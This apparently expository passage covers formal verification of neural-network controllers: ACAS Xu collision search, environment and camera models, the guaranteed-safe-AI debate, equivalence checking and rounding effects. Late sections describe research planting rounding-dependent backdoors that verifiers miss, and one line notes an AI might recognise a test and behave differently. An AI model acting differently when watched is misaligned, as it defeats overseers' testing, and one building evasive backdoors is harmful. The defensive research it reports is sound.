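Properties of single decisions can reveal little about a whole flight. For example, none of the standard properties of the ACAS Xu networks, which advise turns instead of climbs, requires that the aircraft avoid each other. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that the aircraft do avoid each other and found collisions instead.

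The study's assumptions all favoured the system: sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed each advisory instantly, and the intruder flew straight at constant speed. The study also changed the system slightly by rounding the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings before the network received them. This left a finite number of possible inputs, so running the network was enough to find out what it does, without analysing its layers.

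Their method works backwards from the accident:

1. Divide all possible near collisions into small cells by position, speed, heading and previous advisory. The first attempt used 1,267,200 cells.
2. For each cell, compute exactly where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. Run the network on the rounded versions of those earlier states, and keep only the states in which it would have given the required advisory.
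4. Repeat until no earlier states remain, which proves the cell safe, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active. The second result is a complete path from a normal start to a near collision.

The search usually found such a path in less than a minute. Bak and Tran then replayed the starting points without rounding, and the original networks also failed. In the most worrying case, the drone was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back into that path. In another, the advice switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the measured angle to the intruder jumped from −180 to 180 degrees. Both angles describe the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range.

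Random simulation would have made the controller look much safer. Bak and Tran simulated 150 million encounters in which the aircraft were also converging in height, and only about seven ended in a near collision. The drone was flying slower than 344 feet per second in all of those, but the backward search found a case at 964 feet per second.

Bak and Tran obtained a proof for drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, after checking 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. The proof applies to a system that rounds the network's inputs, and Teuber and colleagues object that such a proof covers only a surrogate for the real controller. The objection would no longer apply if the manufacturer built the rounding into the aircraft, which Bak and Tran suggest could help with certification. They point out that a network with rounded inputs behaves like a large lookup table. The ACAS Xu networks were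 meant to replace such a table, and rounding gives up some of their smoothness so that, as with a chip, there are finitely many cases to check.

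## What a proof assumes about the world

Every proof about a feedback loop relies on an environment model, a mathematical description of everything outside the controller. Bak and Tran's model of collision avoidance, for example, had perfect sensors and an intruder that never turned. Chip engineers also need environment models, but can often prove them true.

A block on a chip receives signals from other blocks through a written protocol. Suppose block A sends data to a queue in block B. A must never send while B signals that the queue is full, and B must signal a full queue in time. The proof for each block assumes that the other follows the protocol. Engineers can avoid circular reasoning by arguing one clock cycle at a time. They prove that both blocks follow the protocol in the first cycle, and that if both have followed it so far, each will follow it in the next. By induction, both always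 follow it, so neither assumption remains unproven.

A hardware proof covers only the chip itself. Designers assume that voltage, temperature and clock speed stay within stated limits, so that every gate computes its intended logical function. They can't prove this with logic, but they can add safety margins and test each chip before it ships.

A learned controller's environment includes weather, other people and the controller's own worn parts. The lane-keeping proof assumed that a gust moves the vehicle by at most 0.2 metres per step, which nobody can prove. Measurements can support that limit, and a higher limit is safer to assume, but an environment model has to be narrow enough for the property to hold as well as broad enough to include whatever happens. If gusts can move the vehicle by up to 0.5 metres per step, it still stays within 1 metre of the middle of its lane. If they can move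 it by 0.6 metres, a steady gust pushes it out towards 1.2 metres, so the property is false and no proof exists.

### Modelling choices that change the answer

Most digital controllers sample and hold. They read their sensors at fixed intervals and keep the same output until the next reading. The problems in the 2026 comparison by Sasaki and colleagues generally specify sample-and-hold control. One of the four tools, immrax, can analyse only continuous feedback, in which the network responds at every instant.

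This can change a verdict. Suppose, for example, that a cart starts 1 metre from its target, and the controller sets its speed towards the target equal to the remaining distance. The cart is required to be within 0.3 metres of the target after one second.

- With continuous feedback, the cart slows down all the way and is still 0.37 metres away after one second. It fails.
- With a reading every half second, it travels at full speed for the first half second and covers 0.5 metres, then covers another 0.25. It ends 0.25 metres away and passes.
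- With a reading every 2.5 seconds, it overshoots by 1.5 metres, then by more each time. It never settles.

The same network and the same cart therefore give three different outcomes, and neither continuous feedback nor sampling is always the more cautious assumption.

Something similar may explain the results on the single pendulum. A rod with a weight starts 57 to 67 degrees from upright. The network has to bring it within 57 degrees of upright by half a second and keep it there, without letting it pass upright, until one second. The network updates its output every 0.05 seconds. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved the property with those updates, while immrax found a run with continuous feedback that misses the half-second deadline. Both results can be correct because they concern different systems, but only the first applies to the system in the benchmark.

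The other reported discrepancy is harder to interpret, so the pendulum is the safer example. In attitude control, a network turns a rigid body and must keep it out of an unsafe set of states for three seconds. The other three tools proved that it does. Sasaki and colleagues list the problem as one where continuous feedback visibly changed the outcome, and they record a violation for immrax in their table, but in their text they report that immrax proved the property. The benchmark's wording may have caused the confusion, because it forbids the unsafe set and then says the aim is to show that the specification does not hold.

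People are part of the environment as well. In the comparison's climb-and-descend problem, one starting speed was safe or unsafe depending on how hard the pilot was assumed to accelerate. The software that runs a network can also matter. Ladner and colleagues explain that a counterexample very close to the boundary of a property may be valid on one computer and invalid on another, because the two round differently. The organisers of the 2026 VNN-COMP contest therefore fixed the exact version of the program that checked counterexamples. This makes the verdicts reproducible, but a manufacturer may run the network on a different system.

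### A camera model built from geometry

When a controller takes camera images as input, the environment model also has to include how the world produces those images. A proof requires a description of the images the camera could deliver in each state, and nobody can list all the pixel patterns that look like a runway.

*NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) derives the camera images for an aircraft landing from geometry. It models the runway as two parallel lines and the camera as an ideal pinhole, which places a point in the image according to its sideways distance divided by its distance ahead. The network tools it uses are designed for ReLU networks, which cannot divide one input by another exactly. The paper therefore describes the aircraft's position by where the ends of a runway line appear in the image. This moves the division into the equations of motion, which another part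 of the method handles.

What remains is to decide which pixels the line crosses. For each edge of a pixel, this depends on whether certain weighted sums have the same sign, and two numbers *a* and *b* have the same sign exactly when

|*a* + *b*| = |*a*| + |*b*|

An absolute value can be written with two ReLUs, so the whole camera can be expressed as a ReLU network whose weights come from geometry instead of training. This network needs 68 ReLUs per pixel for each runway line. For a 16-by-16 image with two lines, that is about 35,000 ReLUs, compared with 256 in the controller.

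They joined the two networks, divided the new coordinates into 4,096 cubes, and treated the cubes as the states of a finite state machine. They added a margin for the differences within each cube and applied bounded model checking, as a chip engineer would. Finally, a network verifier checked that the controller's output varied little enough within a cube for the margin to be valid. Each of these checks took 76 seconds on average.

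Santa Cruz and Shoukry report that the controller was safe, but the guarantee is narrow. The proof assumes that the aircraft flies at constant speed in still air, already lined up with the runway. The property rules out only one unsafe combination of position and steep pitch, and doesn't require the aircraft to land on the runway. The model checker checked 20 steps of a tenth of a second each, or two seconds of flight.

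The camera network reproduces the pinhole equations exactly, but its images leave out noise, clouds, glare and dirt on the lens. Each pixel is either black or white, and the paper does not compare the images with photographs. The method suits a runway because a runway is mostly straight lines, and it would be much harder to apply to a street.

### A trained network in place of the camera

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, trained a network to imitate the camera instead. Their controller uses a camera on the right wing to keep a taxiing Cessna near the middle of a runway. They collected 10,000 images from a flight simulator along a 200-metre stretch of one runway.

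They used a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and a second tries to tell them from the originals. The generator *G* receives the aircraft's state *s*, meaning its distance from the centre line and its heading, plus two extra numbers *z*. The extra numbers stand for whatever else affects the picture, such as how much of a painted dash is visible. Connecting the generator to the controller *N* gives a single network with four inputs:

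steering = *N*(*G*(*s*, *z*))

The team divided the possible states into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a tool bounded the steering over every state in the cell and every *z* in the allowed range, and the equations of motion then gave all the cells the aircraft could enter next. An aircraft that starts almost anywhere on the runway with a small enough heading error never leaves the runway. If it starts anywhere between the edges, heading within 10 degrees of straight ahead, it ends up near the centre within 16 seconds. The set of cells it could be in then stops changing, so the result holds indefinitely.

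This proof covers only images that the generator can produce. To measure how well these match the originals, Katz and colleagues searched for the closest generated image to each training image. They measured distance on a scale where changing one pixel from white to black counts as 1. The distances helped in choosing between generators, because they were clearly larger for a candidate that never produced large parts of the centre-line dashes. For the generator they used, even the worst match differed from the original only by a slight error in the angle of the runway's edge.

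The measure doesn't close the gap, though, because the generator is unlikely to reproduce any original image exactly, and a controller can react differently to two nearly identical images. A stronger proof would cover every image within some distance of a generated one. Katz and colleagues list combining the generator with noise as future work, along with covering other weather and times of day. Both the training images and the comparison came from a simulator, so the results provide little evidence about a real camera.

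The team also had to simplify the images the controller received. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) describes reducing them from colour pictures of 200 by 360 pixels (216,000 numbers) to greyscale pictures of 8 by 16 (128 numbers).

The choice of timing matters here too. Katz and colleagues assumed one control decision per second. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, repeated the analysis at other rates:

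| Decisions per second | Share of states with a safety result |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 89% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 100 | 0% |
| Continuous | 84% |

Faster decisions usually improve control, so the fall to zero is probably a fault of the method. Each cell is about 17 centimetres wide, and the aircraft moves at most 5 centimetres in each step of a hundredth of a second. But the method records only which cells the aircraft might touch, so its analysis allows an aircraft drifting slowly outwards to cross a whole cell at every step. That would require a sideways speed of about 17 metres per second, which no taxiing aircraft could reach.

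For continuous control, ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues replaced the network in each cell with a simple linear formula plus an error allowance. The 84% depends on those allowances being large enough. When they tried to prove this, network verifiers returned no answer for about 80% of the cells, even with time limits of up to 12 hours, so the 84% is an encouraging estimate that has not yet been proved.

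### Proofs that allow for wrong estimates

A proof can also leave the images out and assume only that the controller's estimate of its own position is not too far wrong. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, write the estimate as the true state *x* plus an error *e* within some bound *ē*:

estimate = *x* + *e*, with |*e*| ≤ *ē*

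The method works backwards in time over a grid of states. For each state, it computes how close the system could come to failure if the error were as harmful as possible at every moment. If the system stays clear of failure even in this worst case, the state is safe. The proof does not depend on what caused the error, so it covers glare, noise and mistakes by the network, provided the resulting error stays within the bound.

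For the taxiing aircraft, Lin and colleagues chose the bound from errors on a set of simulator images. The aircraft was safe for 20 seconds from its starting position when the bound contained 99.68% of those errors, but not when it contained 99.7%. They then varied the two numbers used to turn the estimate into a steering command, and found values that kept the aircraft safe with the 99.7% bound.

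The 99.68% figure is not a probability of safety. The proof overstates the risk by assuming that errors are as harmful as possible at every moment, which is rarely the case. But it also leaves out three errors in every thousand even in the simulator, and at dusk or in rain the errors could be much larger and could persist from one image to the next.

In their other example, a lunar rover saves energy by driving with its headlights off, but its position estimate gets worse by up to 0.1 metres every second. Turning on the lights resets the error. The method computes how long the rover can safely drive in the dark from each state, and the rover turns on its lights before that time runs out. The controller is a neural network, and α,β-CROWN bounds its outputs. This example is closer to chip practice than the others because the system acts to keep its own assumption true. But the limit of 0.1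 metres per second is itself an assumption about the moon and the camera.

Lin and colleagues describe other work from 2025 that builds an allowance for estimation errors into a safety certificate without fixing the size of the errors in advance. They think such certificates remain hard to construct for general systems.

### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to apply the same approach to AI in general. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a sufficiently dangerous AI system should come with a quantitative safety guarantee. The guarantee requires a world model, which describes how the system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

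The lane-keeping proof already has this form. The equation of motion and the limit on gusts are its world model, staying within 1 metre of the middle is its specification, and the check of the inductive invariant is its verifier. The proposal is ambitious because its world model should, by definition, include every future effect that matters to the specification, with over-approximation where feasible. The guarantee can be weaker than an absolute proof, such as a limit on the probability of harm or an estimate of that limit that improves with more computation. Developers may also use many world models at once to reflect their uncertainty.

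Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot justify enough confidence in an AI system. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, and users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A self-driving car may drive a million miles without trouble, but that result no longer applies if other drivers get used to such cars and become more aggressive. An AI system might also recognise a test and behave differently. These are good reasons to want more than tests, though a world model could miss the change in drivers' behaviour just as easily.

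### Whether adequate world models are possible

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that proofs apply to symbols and not to the world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. They proved that certain internal faults would not make the program fail, but they proved nothing about the landing itself, or even about a short circuit in the computer. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk.

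Dickson's main example is a machine that makes DNA. A proof that no sequence it produces could harm anyone would require a world model that predicts what an unfamiliar virus does in a human body. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The model would also need data about the particular body, and mapping one-millionth of a human brain had taken Google years. The effects of misinformation may be even harder to predict, because a chatbot's developer cannot know who will read a message or what they will do with it. Hatfield-Dodds agrees about the biology in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, calling the modelling "so wildly past the state of the art" that it is hard to describe.

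The argument is strong, but it assumes more detail than some proofs would need. The lane-keeping proof, for example, assumes a limit on gusts instead of modeling the weather. One commenter on Dickson's essay similarly objected that the actual proposals concern narrower questions, such as whether a machine can make certain dangerous sequences. A program can compare an order with a list of known pathogens without simulating anyone. But a proof about that program wouldn't cover a new pathogen missing from the list, so whoever writes the specification would still have to work out the difficult biology.

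Steve Omohundro, who had proposed provably safe systems with Max Tegmark, replied to *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that engineers don't have to verify existing systems, because they can design new ones that can be verified. He also argued that physicists already know the laws behind everyday events, and that engineering disciplines have reliable models based on them. Other commenters disputed this. One replied that engineers rarely derive such models from fundamental physics, and instead rely on measurements and overbuild their systems to suppress the effects they can't model. This is a fair description of chip design, where engineers work hard to keep physical effects from changing the chip's logical behavior.

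Another commenter gave an example that involves no physics. Suppose a program must not harm other computers on the internet, and one of them has an unknown bug that a series of ordinary requests would trigger. A proof that the program is harmless would need a description of every such bug. Proving that software does what its owner wants is much easier than proving that it harms nothing else.

When pressed, Omohundro described a narrower goal: protecting infrastructure such as software, cryptography and the hardware that runs AI. An untrusted AI could supply a design together with a proof, and a small trusted program would check the proof before anyone used the design. Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026. Such progress would strengthen the case for generating proofs automatically. Dickson accepted that AI would help with proofs but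 doubted that it would soon help enough with models and specifications, and progress in theorem proving does less to address that doubt.

Dickson also asks how anyone would know that a proof describes the machine they are using. Chip companies use equivalence checks and tests of the finished silicon to check this, but they own the design and can inspect it. Someone using a chatbot over the internet cannot tell which system is answering.

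Much of the disagreement is about whether an over-approximation of the world can be both true and tight enough to prove a useful system safe. One probably exists for wind on a straight road. But the only certainly true description of people reading a persuasive message is that they might do almost anything, and no useful chatbot would be provably safe under that description. Dickson therefore seems right about the broadest goals, at least for now, while Omohundro's narrower goals look partly achievable.

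### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The best-known attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a programme Dalrymple started at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Ammann recalls in *Safeguarded AI* that the original plan, in early 2024, was to show that frontier AI could bring economic benefits in safety-critical fields. The programme's Technical Area 1 would build the tools, and Technical Area 2 would develop AI systems that use them.

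In November 2025, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* announced that, because of the speed of progress in frontier AI, the programme would stop investing in specialised AI systems and expand the toolkit instead. ARIA has since cancelled Technical Area 2. A 2026 update to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a shift towards applications, probably starting with cybersecurity and microelectronics. In both fields, much of a system's environment consists of other digital systems, which engineers can describe exactly. ARIA hasn't presented the shift as a retreat from modelling the physical world, however, and it may still widen the programme.

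## Equivalence checking between two versions of a network

An equivalence proof shows that two versions of a design behave the same, so it needs no model of the world and no specification beyond the older version. Chip companies rely on such proofs constantly. Before an RTL design is manufactured, software tools translate it into gates, shrink it, rearrange it for speed and add circuits for testing the finished chip, and engineers make late repairs by hand. Any of these changes could introduce an error, and an equivalence proof saves engineers from repeating every earlier check after each change.

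Developers also change networks between training and use. They quantize them, prune them (remove weights that seem to matter little) or distil them (train a smaller network to imitate a larger one), and may later retrain them on new data. An equivalence proof could in principle extend results proved for the old network to the new one after any of these changes, but it suits some changes much better than others.

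### Comparing two circuits

To compare two circuits, a tool joins them into a miter. It connects both circuits to the same inputs and feeds each pair of corresponding outputs into an XOR gate, which gives 1 when they differ. An OR gate then combines the results. If a SAT solver proves that no input makes the final output 1, the circuits are equivalent.

For designs with memory, the tool usually pairs each flip-flop in one version with its counterpart in the other. It then checks that all pairs start with equal values and that, if they are equal in one clock cycle, they will be equal in the next. Equality of all pairs is then an inductive invariant, so the tool only needs to compare the combinational logic for one step.

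Even one step can involve too much logic to compare at once, so the tool looks for matching points inside the two circuits. Suppose the old version computes a signal *p* and the new version computes *q*:

*p* = (*a* ∧ *b*) ∨ (*a* ∧ *c*)

*q* = *a* ∧ (*b* ∨ *c*)

The final outputs are *p* XOR *d* and *q* XOR *d*, where *d* comes from a large block that both versions share. The tool simulates the circuits on random inputs and finds that *p* and *q* agree on all of them. This doesn't prove that *p* and *q* are equal, but the solver can prove it by checking the eight combinations of *a*, *b* and *c*. The tool then merges *p* and *q* into one wire. Both outputs are now the XOR of that wire and *d*, so they must be equal, and the solver doesn't have to analyze the block that produces *d*.

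On a real chip, the tool repeats this many times, working from the inputs towards the outputs. The method depends on the two versions having similar internal structure. If someone replaces a multiplier with one that has a completely different design, few internal signals match, and the solver may have to compare the two multipliers as a whole, which is notoriously hard.

### What counts as equivalent for a network

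Two versions of a network almost never give exactly the same numbers, so researchers use looser definitions. Two networks *f* and *g* are ε-equivalent if their outputs differ by at most ε for every allowed input:

|*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*)| ≤ ε

Two versions of a network are top-1 equivalent if they always give the highest score to the same option. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) credits this definition to a 2020 paper by Kleine Büning, Kern and Sinz.

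Neither definition implies the other. If a network scores two options at 5.00 and 4.99, a change of 0.02 in one score can reverse its choice. Adding 100 to every score changes no choices but makes the outputs differ by 100. ε-equivalence makes more sense for a cruise controller that outputs an acceleration, while for ACAS Xu both versions need to select the same advisory. In the worst case, both kinds of equivalence are as hard to check as an ordinary property of a ReLU network.

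### Tracking the difference

The obvious approach is to bound each network's output separately and compare the results. A pair of one-unit networks shows why this works badly:

*f*(*x*) = ReLU(0.74*x*), *g*(*x*) = ReLU(0.75*x*), with *x* between 0 and 10

*f* and *g* receive the same *x*, but their output ranges don't show which outputs occur together. The output of *f* ranges from 0 to 7.4 and that of *g* from 0 to 7.5, so from the ranges alone, the outputs could differ by as much as 7.5, with *f* at its lowest and *g* at its highest.

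Differential analysis directly tracks the difference between corresponding values in the two networks. Before the ReLUs, the difference is 0.01*x*, which is at most 0.1. A ReLU cannot enlarge it, because the difference between two ReLU outputs always lies between zero and the difference between their inputs. The networks are therefore 0.1-equivalent.

Linear bounds on the separate networks would also give 0.1 here, since both outputs are multiples of *x*. If *x* can range from −10 to 10, however, both ReLUs bend within the range. Each then needs its own allowance for error, and the bound must allow for the two errors pointing in opposite directions. The resulting bound is about 3.8, while tracking the difference still gives 0.1.

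In later layers, the difference has two sources. Let *h* and *h*′ be the values that reach a layer in *f* and *g*, and let *V* and *W* be the layer's weights in each. Then:

*Wh*′ − *Vh* = *V*(*h*′ − *h*) + (*W* − *V*)*h*′

The first term carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and the second adds the effect of this layer's changed weights. If the next layer multiplies by 2 in *f* and by 2.1 in *g*, the bound becomes 2 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 7.5 = 0.95. Computing a separate range for each network would allow a difference of up to 15.75.

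This example also shows how the method differs from its counterpart in chip design. When two wires in a chip match, the tool merges them and can ignore the logic behind them. Two matching units in a network are only close to each other, so the tool has to track the difference between them through later layers. In this example, the difference grew almost tenfold in one layer.

### Which copies keep their matching points

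A quantized copy of a network is well suited to differential analysis because each of its units corresponds to one unit of the original, with slightly rounded weights. The tool can therefore compare the units in pairs, and their values should be similar. Pruning also preserves this pairing, though removing many weights can move the values further apart.

Distillation usually destroys the pairing, since the smaller network has different layers and training gives its units their own roles. Retraining from scratch has the same effect, even with an unchanged layout, because unit 7 in one network has no particular relation to unit 7 in the other. Light retraining from the old weights may keep most pairs close.

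*MUC-G4* (2025) takes combinations of on and off units that a solver has proved impossible in the original network and tests whether they are also impossible in a compressed copy. Most were still impossible in quantized copies, and an acceptable share were in pruned copies. However, pruning could make the units less similar to the originals, so the remaining search took more computation.

### Results from differential tools

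Paulsen, Wang and Wang introduced differential analysis for networks in 2020 with ReluDiff. The same group's NeuroDiff followed later that year with tighter bounds. VeryDiff, by Teuber and colleagues, tracks the difference between the two networks with zonotopes, which are sets described by a centre and a list of directions in which a point may move. It uses one zonotope for each network and one for the difference. All three share the directions that come from the input, so the analysis takes into account that both networks receive the same *x*. If the bound is too loose, VeryDiff splits the input region in half and tries again.

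The table shows how many cases each tool settled when the second network was a pruned copy of the first, in some cases with further training. MILPEquiv is the 2020 method of Kleine Büning, Kern and Sinz. NNEquiv is a 2021 method that analyses both networks without comparing their weights. Marabou is a general network verifier.

| Tool | ACAS Xu: proved | ACAS Xu: counterexamples | Digit recognition: proved | Digit recognition: counterexamples |
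|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeryDiff | 150 | 153 | 352 | 62 |
| α,β-CROWN | 121 | 150 | 175 | 110 |
| Marabou | 110 | 109 | 10 | 24 |
| NNEquiv | 37 | 142 | 0 | 103 |
| MILPEquiv | 16 | 3 | not reported | not reported |

On ACAS Xu cases that both tools solved, VeryDiff was typically 15 times faster than α,β-CROWN. α,β-CROWN was better at finding counterexamples for the digit networks, probably because it searches for them more aggressively. In a separate comparison, VeryDiff proved 169 ACAS Xu cases and 457 digit cases, while NeuroDiff proved 121 and 410. These figures are from 2024 and may understate what general verifiers can now do. Differential tools should still keep some of their advantage, because they use information that is lost when the two networks are bounded separately.

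Differential analysis did not help with top-1 equivalence checking and even slowed it down. It bounds how much the scores can differ between versions, but unless that bound is zero, it cannot rule out a change in the top choice. For example, the analysis might prove that the gap between two options' scores changes by at most 0.1. If the original scores both options equally and picks the first, the copy could still score the second 0.1 higher and pick it instead.

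Teuber and colleagues therefore require the same choice only when the original network is confident. Networks often turn their scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax. If the top option has probability at least δ, it leads every other option by at least

ln(δ / (1 − δ))

For a confidence of 90%, this is about 2.2. If the analysis proves that no lead shrinks by 2.2 or more, the copy must make the same choice as the original whenever the original is at least 90% confident.

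The tests used networks that classify sprays of particles at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, where strict time limits make pruned copies attractive. VeryDiff proved equivalence in 77 cases and α,β-CROWN in 18. The proofs covered large regions of the input space, not just small changes to single examples. Some of them mean little in practice, because for three networks both tools could prove equivalence only where the original network was at least 99.99999% confident.

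Other work gives up certainty in exchange for scale. *SimCert* (2026) offers probabilistic certificates that a compressed network behaves like the original.

### Equivalent networks in a feedback loop

An ε-equivalence proof assumes that both networks receive the same input. In a feedback loop, this is true only for the first decision. A slightly different action leads to a slightly different state, so the two networks receive different inputs for the second decision.

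In *Approximate Conformance Checking for Closed-Loop Systems With Neural Network Controllers*, Habeeb, Gupta and Prabhakar (2024) call two controllers (*L*, ε)-conformant if, whenever their inputs differ by δ, their outputs differ by at most *L*δ + ε. To check this, they build something close to a miter by merging the two networks into one and adding pairs of ReLUs that compute absolute differences. The merged network outputs both the distance between the inputs and the distance between the outputs, so an ordinary network verifier can look for a violation of the bound.

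For a linear plant, the definition limits how far apart the two systems can drift. Suppose the next state is *a* times the current state plus *b* times the action, with *a* and *b* positive, and let *r* = *a* + *bL*. If *r* is not 1, the distance after *k* steps is at most

*b*ε(*r*ᵏ − 1) / (*r* − 1)

If this distance is smaller than the original system's distance from any unsafe state, the new system is safe for those *k* steps as well.

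The bound can grow quickly. In the lane-keeping example, *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.5. Suppose a new controller always outputs 0.01 more than the old one. The two are conformant with *L* = 1 and ε = 0.01, so *r* is 1.5. The bound on the distance between the vehicles is then 0.57 metres after 10 steps and 33 metres after 20. In the same wind, they would never be more than a centimetre apart, because both controllers steer back towards the middle. The formula doesn't account for this because it uses only the size of each controller's reaction, not its direction.

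Newer differential tools can handle inputs that differ. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that follows two nearby inputs through one network to show that it classifies both the same way if it is confident about both. The method checked networks with up to 500 ReLUs in a layer, whereas the previous method managed only 15 ReLUs in total. Extending it to two networks with different weights would bring it closer to what a feedback loop requires.

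### The network in the proof and the network in use

Even without deliberate changes, every network has two versions: the mathematical function in the proof, which usually uses exact arithmetic, and the program that runs on a machine, which rounds. Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that attackers can exploit this difference. They also made a verifier give wrong results by altering a network's weights or structure, and argued that a verifier that ignores rounding offers no guarantee against a malicious input or network.

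Rounding also makes the order of additions matter. A standard 32-bit number cannot represent 2²⁴ + 1, so adding 1 to 2²⁴ leaves it unchanged:

2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ = 0

2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 = 1

With 64-bit numbers both sums are 1. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) added units to a digit classifier. These units compute a sum of this kind and trigger hidden bad behaviour when the result indicates a particular precision or order of operations. The classifier's accuracy was 98.11% with the trigger off and 0.11% with it on.

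In one case, with PyTorch running on a graphics processor, the bad behaviour appeared when the network processed one picture at a time and disappeared when it processed ten at once. The weights and pictures were the same, but the software added the numbers in a different order.

Szász and colleagues then tested eight verifiers, one of them in three configurations. All of them missed the backdoor that depended on precision and the hardest one that depended on order. None of the eight computing environments in the study triggered that last backdoor, so it is a weaker practical threat than the others, but a verifier that is said to cover every possible run should still have found it.

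These networks were deliberately designed as traps. In an ordinary network, rounding usually changes the outputs only slightly, so the practical danger is near the boundary of a property, where a slight change can reverse the result. Numerical analysts have bounds on the rounding error in a sum that apply whatever the order of addition, so a verifier could in principle require a safety margin larger than the worst rounding error. The margin would have to account for the network's weights and precision, and it would grow from layer to layer.

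The same problem arises when judges check counterexamples in the VNN-COMP contest. The 2026 rules allow no tolerance on the input, but Ladner and colleagues explain that the output may miss the conditions by up to 0.0001 when the judges run the network. A counterexample that passes only because of this tolerance earns full points, but the judges do not use it to mark another tool's proof as wrong.

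In chip design, the RTL fixes how every addition rounds and the order in which the additions happen, so an equivalence checker can compare the gates with the RTL bit by bit. A network file lists layers and weights but normally leaves the order of additions to the software library and the processor, so an equivalence check has no exact reference to use.

One solution is to specify those details too. Szász and colleagues note that bound propagation covers the deployed network if both follow the same order, precision and rounding rules. Another is to use integers, which give the same sum in any order as long as they do not overflow. The quantized networks that Henzinger and colleagues verified exactly as they run have this advantage.

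### Language models that answer differently each time

The order of operations can change the text a language model produces. A server usually handles requests from many users in one batch, and the size of the batch can change how the processor groups its additions, which slightly changes the model's scores for the possible next words. If two words are almost tied, this may change which one the model outputs, and everything after it can differ because each new word depends on the earlier ones.

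The output can vary even when the model always picks the highest-scoring word. In 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab identified batching as a main cause. The result looks random to a user because it depends on how busy the server is. Software can prevent this by adding numbers in the same order for every batch size, but it may run more slowly.

Variation in a model's outputs is a problem for any check that treats the deployed model as one fixed function. Two copies with identical weights can fail a top-1 equivalence test against each other. The variation also makes failures harder to investigate. If an agent based on a language model deletes the wrong file, engineers may rerun the task and see it finish correctly.

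### Reusing a proof after retraining

Developers retrain a controller to change what it does, so if the new version were equivalent to the old one everywhere, the retraining would have achieved nothing. When chip engineers add a feature, they check the changed design against its properties again instead of using equivalence checking to approve it.

Equivalence checking can still be useful for inputs where the network's behaviour should stay the same. For example, developers might retrain a collision-avoidance network to handle slow aircraft better and require it to keep its old advice for fast ones. On all other inputs, the new network needs its own proof. *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* points out that an earlier safety result may no longer hold after fine-tuning (limited retraining that starts from the existing weights), or after the network meets inputs outside the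 range the proof covered.

The old proof may still speed up the new one. *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks* (Ugare, Singh and Misailovic, 2022) does this with a tool called FANC. The tool stores proof templates, which are sets of values at a hidden layer from which the rest of the network is certain to satisfy the property. Suppose a unit computes 5*x*₁ + 5*x*₂, where *x*₁ lies between 0 and 0.1 and *x*₂ between 0.3 and 0.4. Its value lies between 1.5 and 2.5, and the tool might widen this range to, say, 1 to 3 without breaking the proof for the remaining layers. If compression changes the first weight from 5 to 6, the unit's range becomes 1.5 to 2.6, which still fits within the widened range.

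FANC first adjusts the template to make it valid for the copy's later layers. A proof about the copy can then stop as soon as the computed values fit inside the template. This saves time when many properties concern the same picture, such as one for each place where an attacker might put a sticker. FANC made verification up to 4.1 times faster for quantized copies, with a median of 1.55, and up to 2.8 times faster for pruned copies, with a median of 1.48.

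*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents IVAN, which reuses the way an earlier proof split the problem into cases. In one small example, the original proof computed bounds nine times: once for the whole problem, three times for intermediate cases and five times for final ones. For the updated network, IVAN can start from the five final cases. It also discards splits that did little to improve the bounds, which leaves three. The verifier still checks every case on the new network, so an unsuitable old proof wastes time but cannot lead to a false result.

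IVAN was on average 2.4 times faster than starting again for quantized image classifiers and 3.8 times faster for quantized ACAS Xu networks. In the best case, a proof took 1.7 seconds instead of 75.5. The gains were usually larger with 16-bit weights than with 8-bit ones, which differ more from the original.

Suppose the original proof shows that a network's output stays at least *m* above the limit in every case, and that the vector of values entering the last layer never has a length greater than η. Then the same cases also prove the property after the last layer's weights change, as long as the total change is at most *m*/η. If *m* is 0.5 and η is 10, the weights can change by a total of 0.05. When *m* is close to zero, the proof covers only very small changes.

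Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues also measured when reuse stops helping by changing every weight at random. In the table, a number below 1 means reusing the old proof was slower than starting again.

| Network | Weights changed by 2% | By 5% | By 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 1.65 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| Digits, convolutional | 1.97 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Small pictures, standard | 1.29 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
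| Small pictures, wide | 1.42 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
| Small pictures, deep | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.05 |

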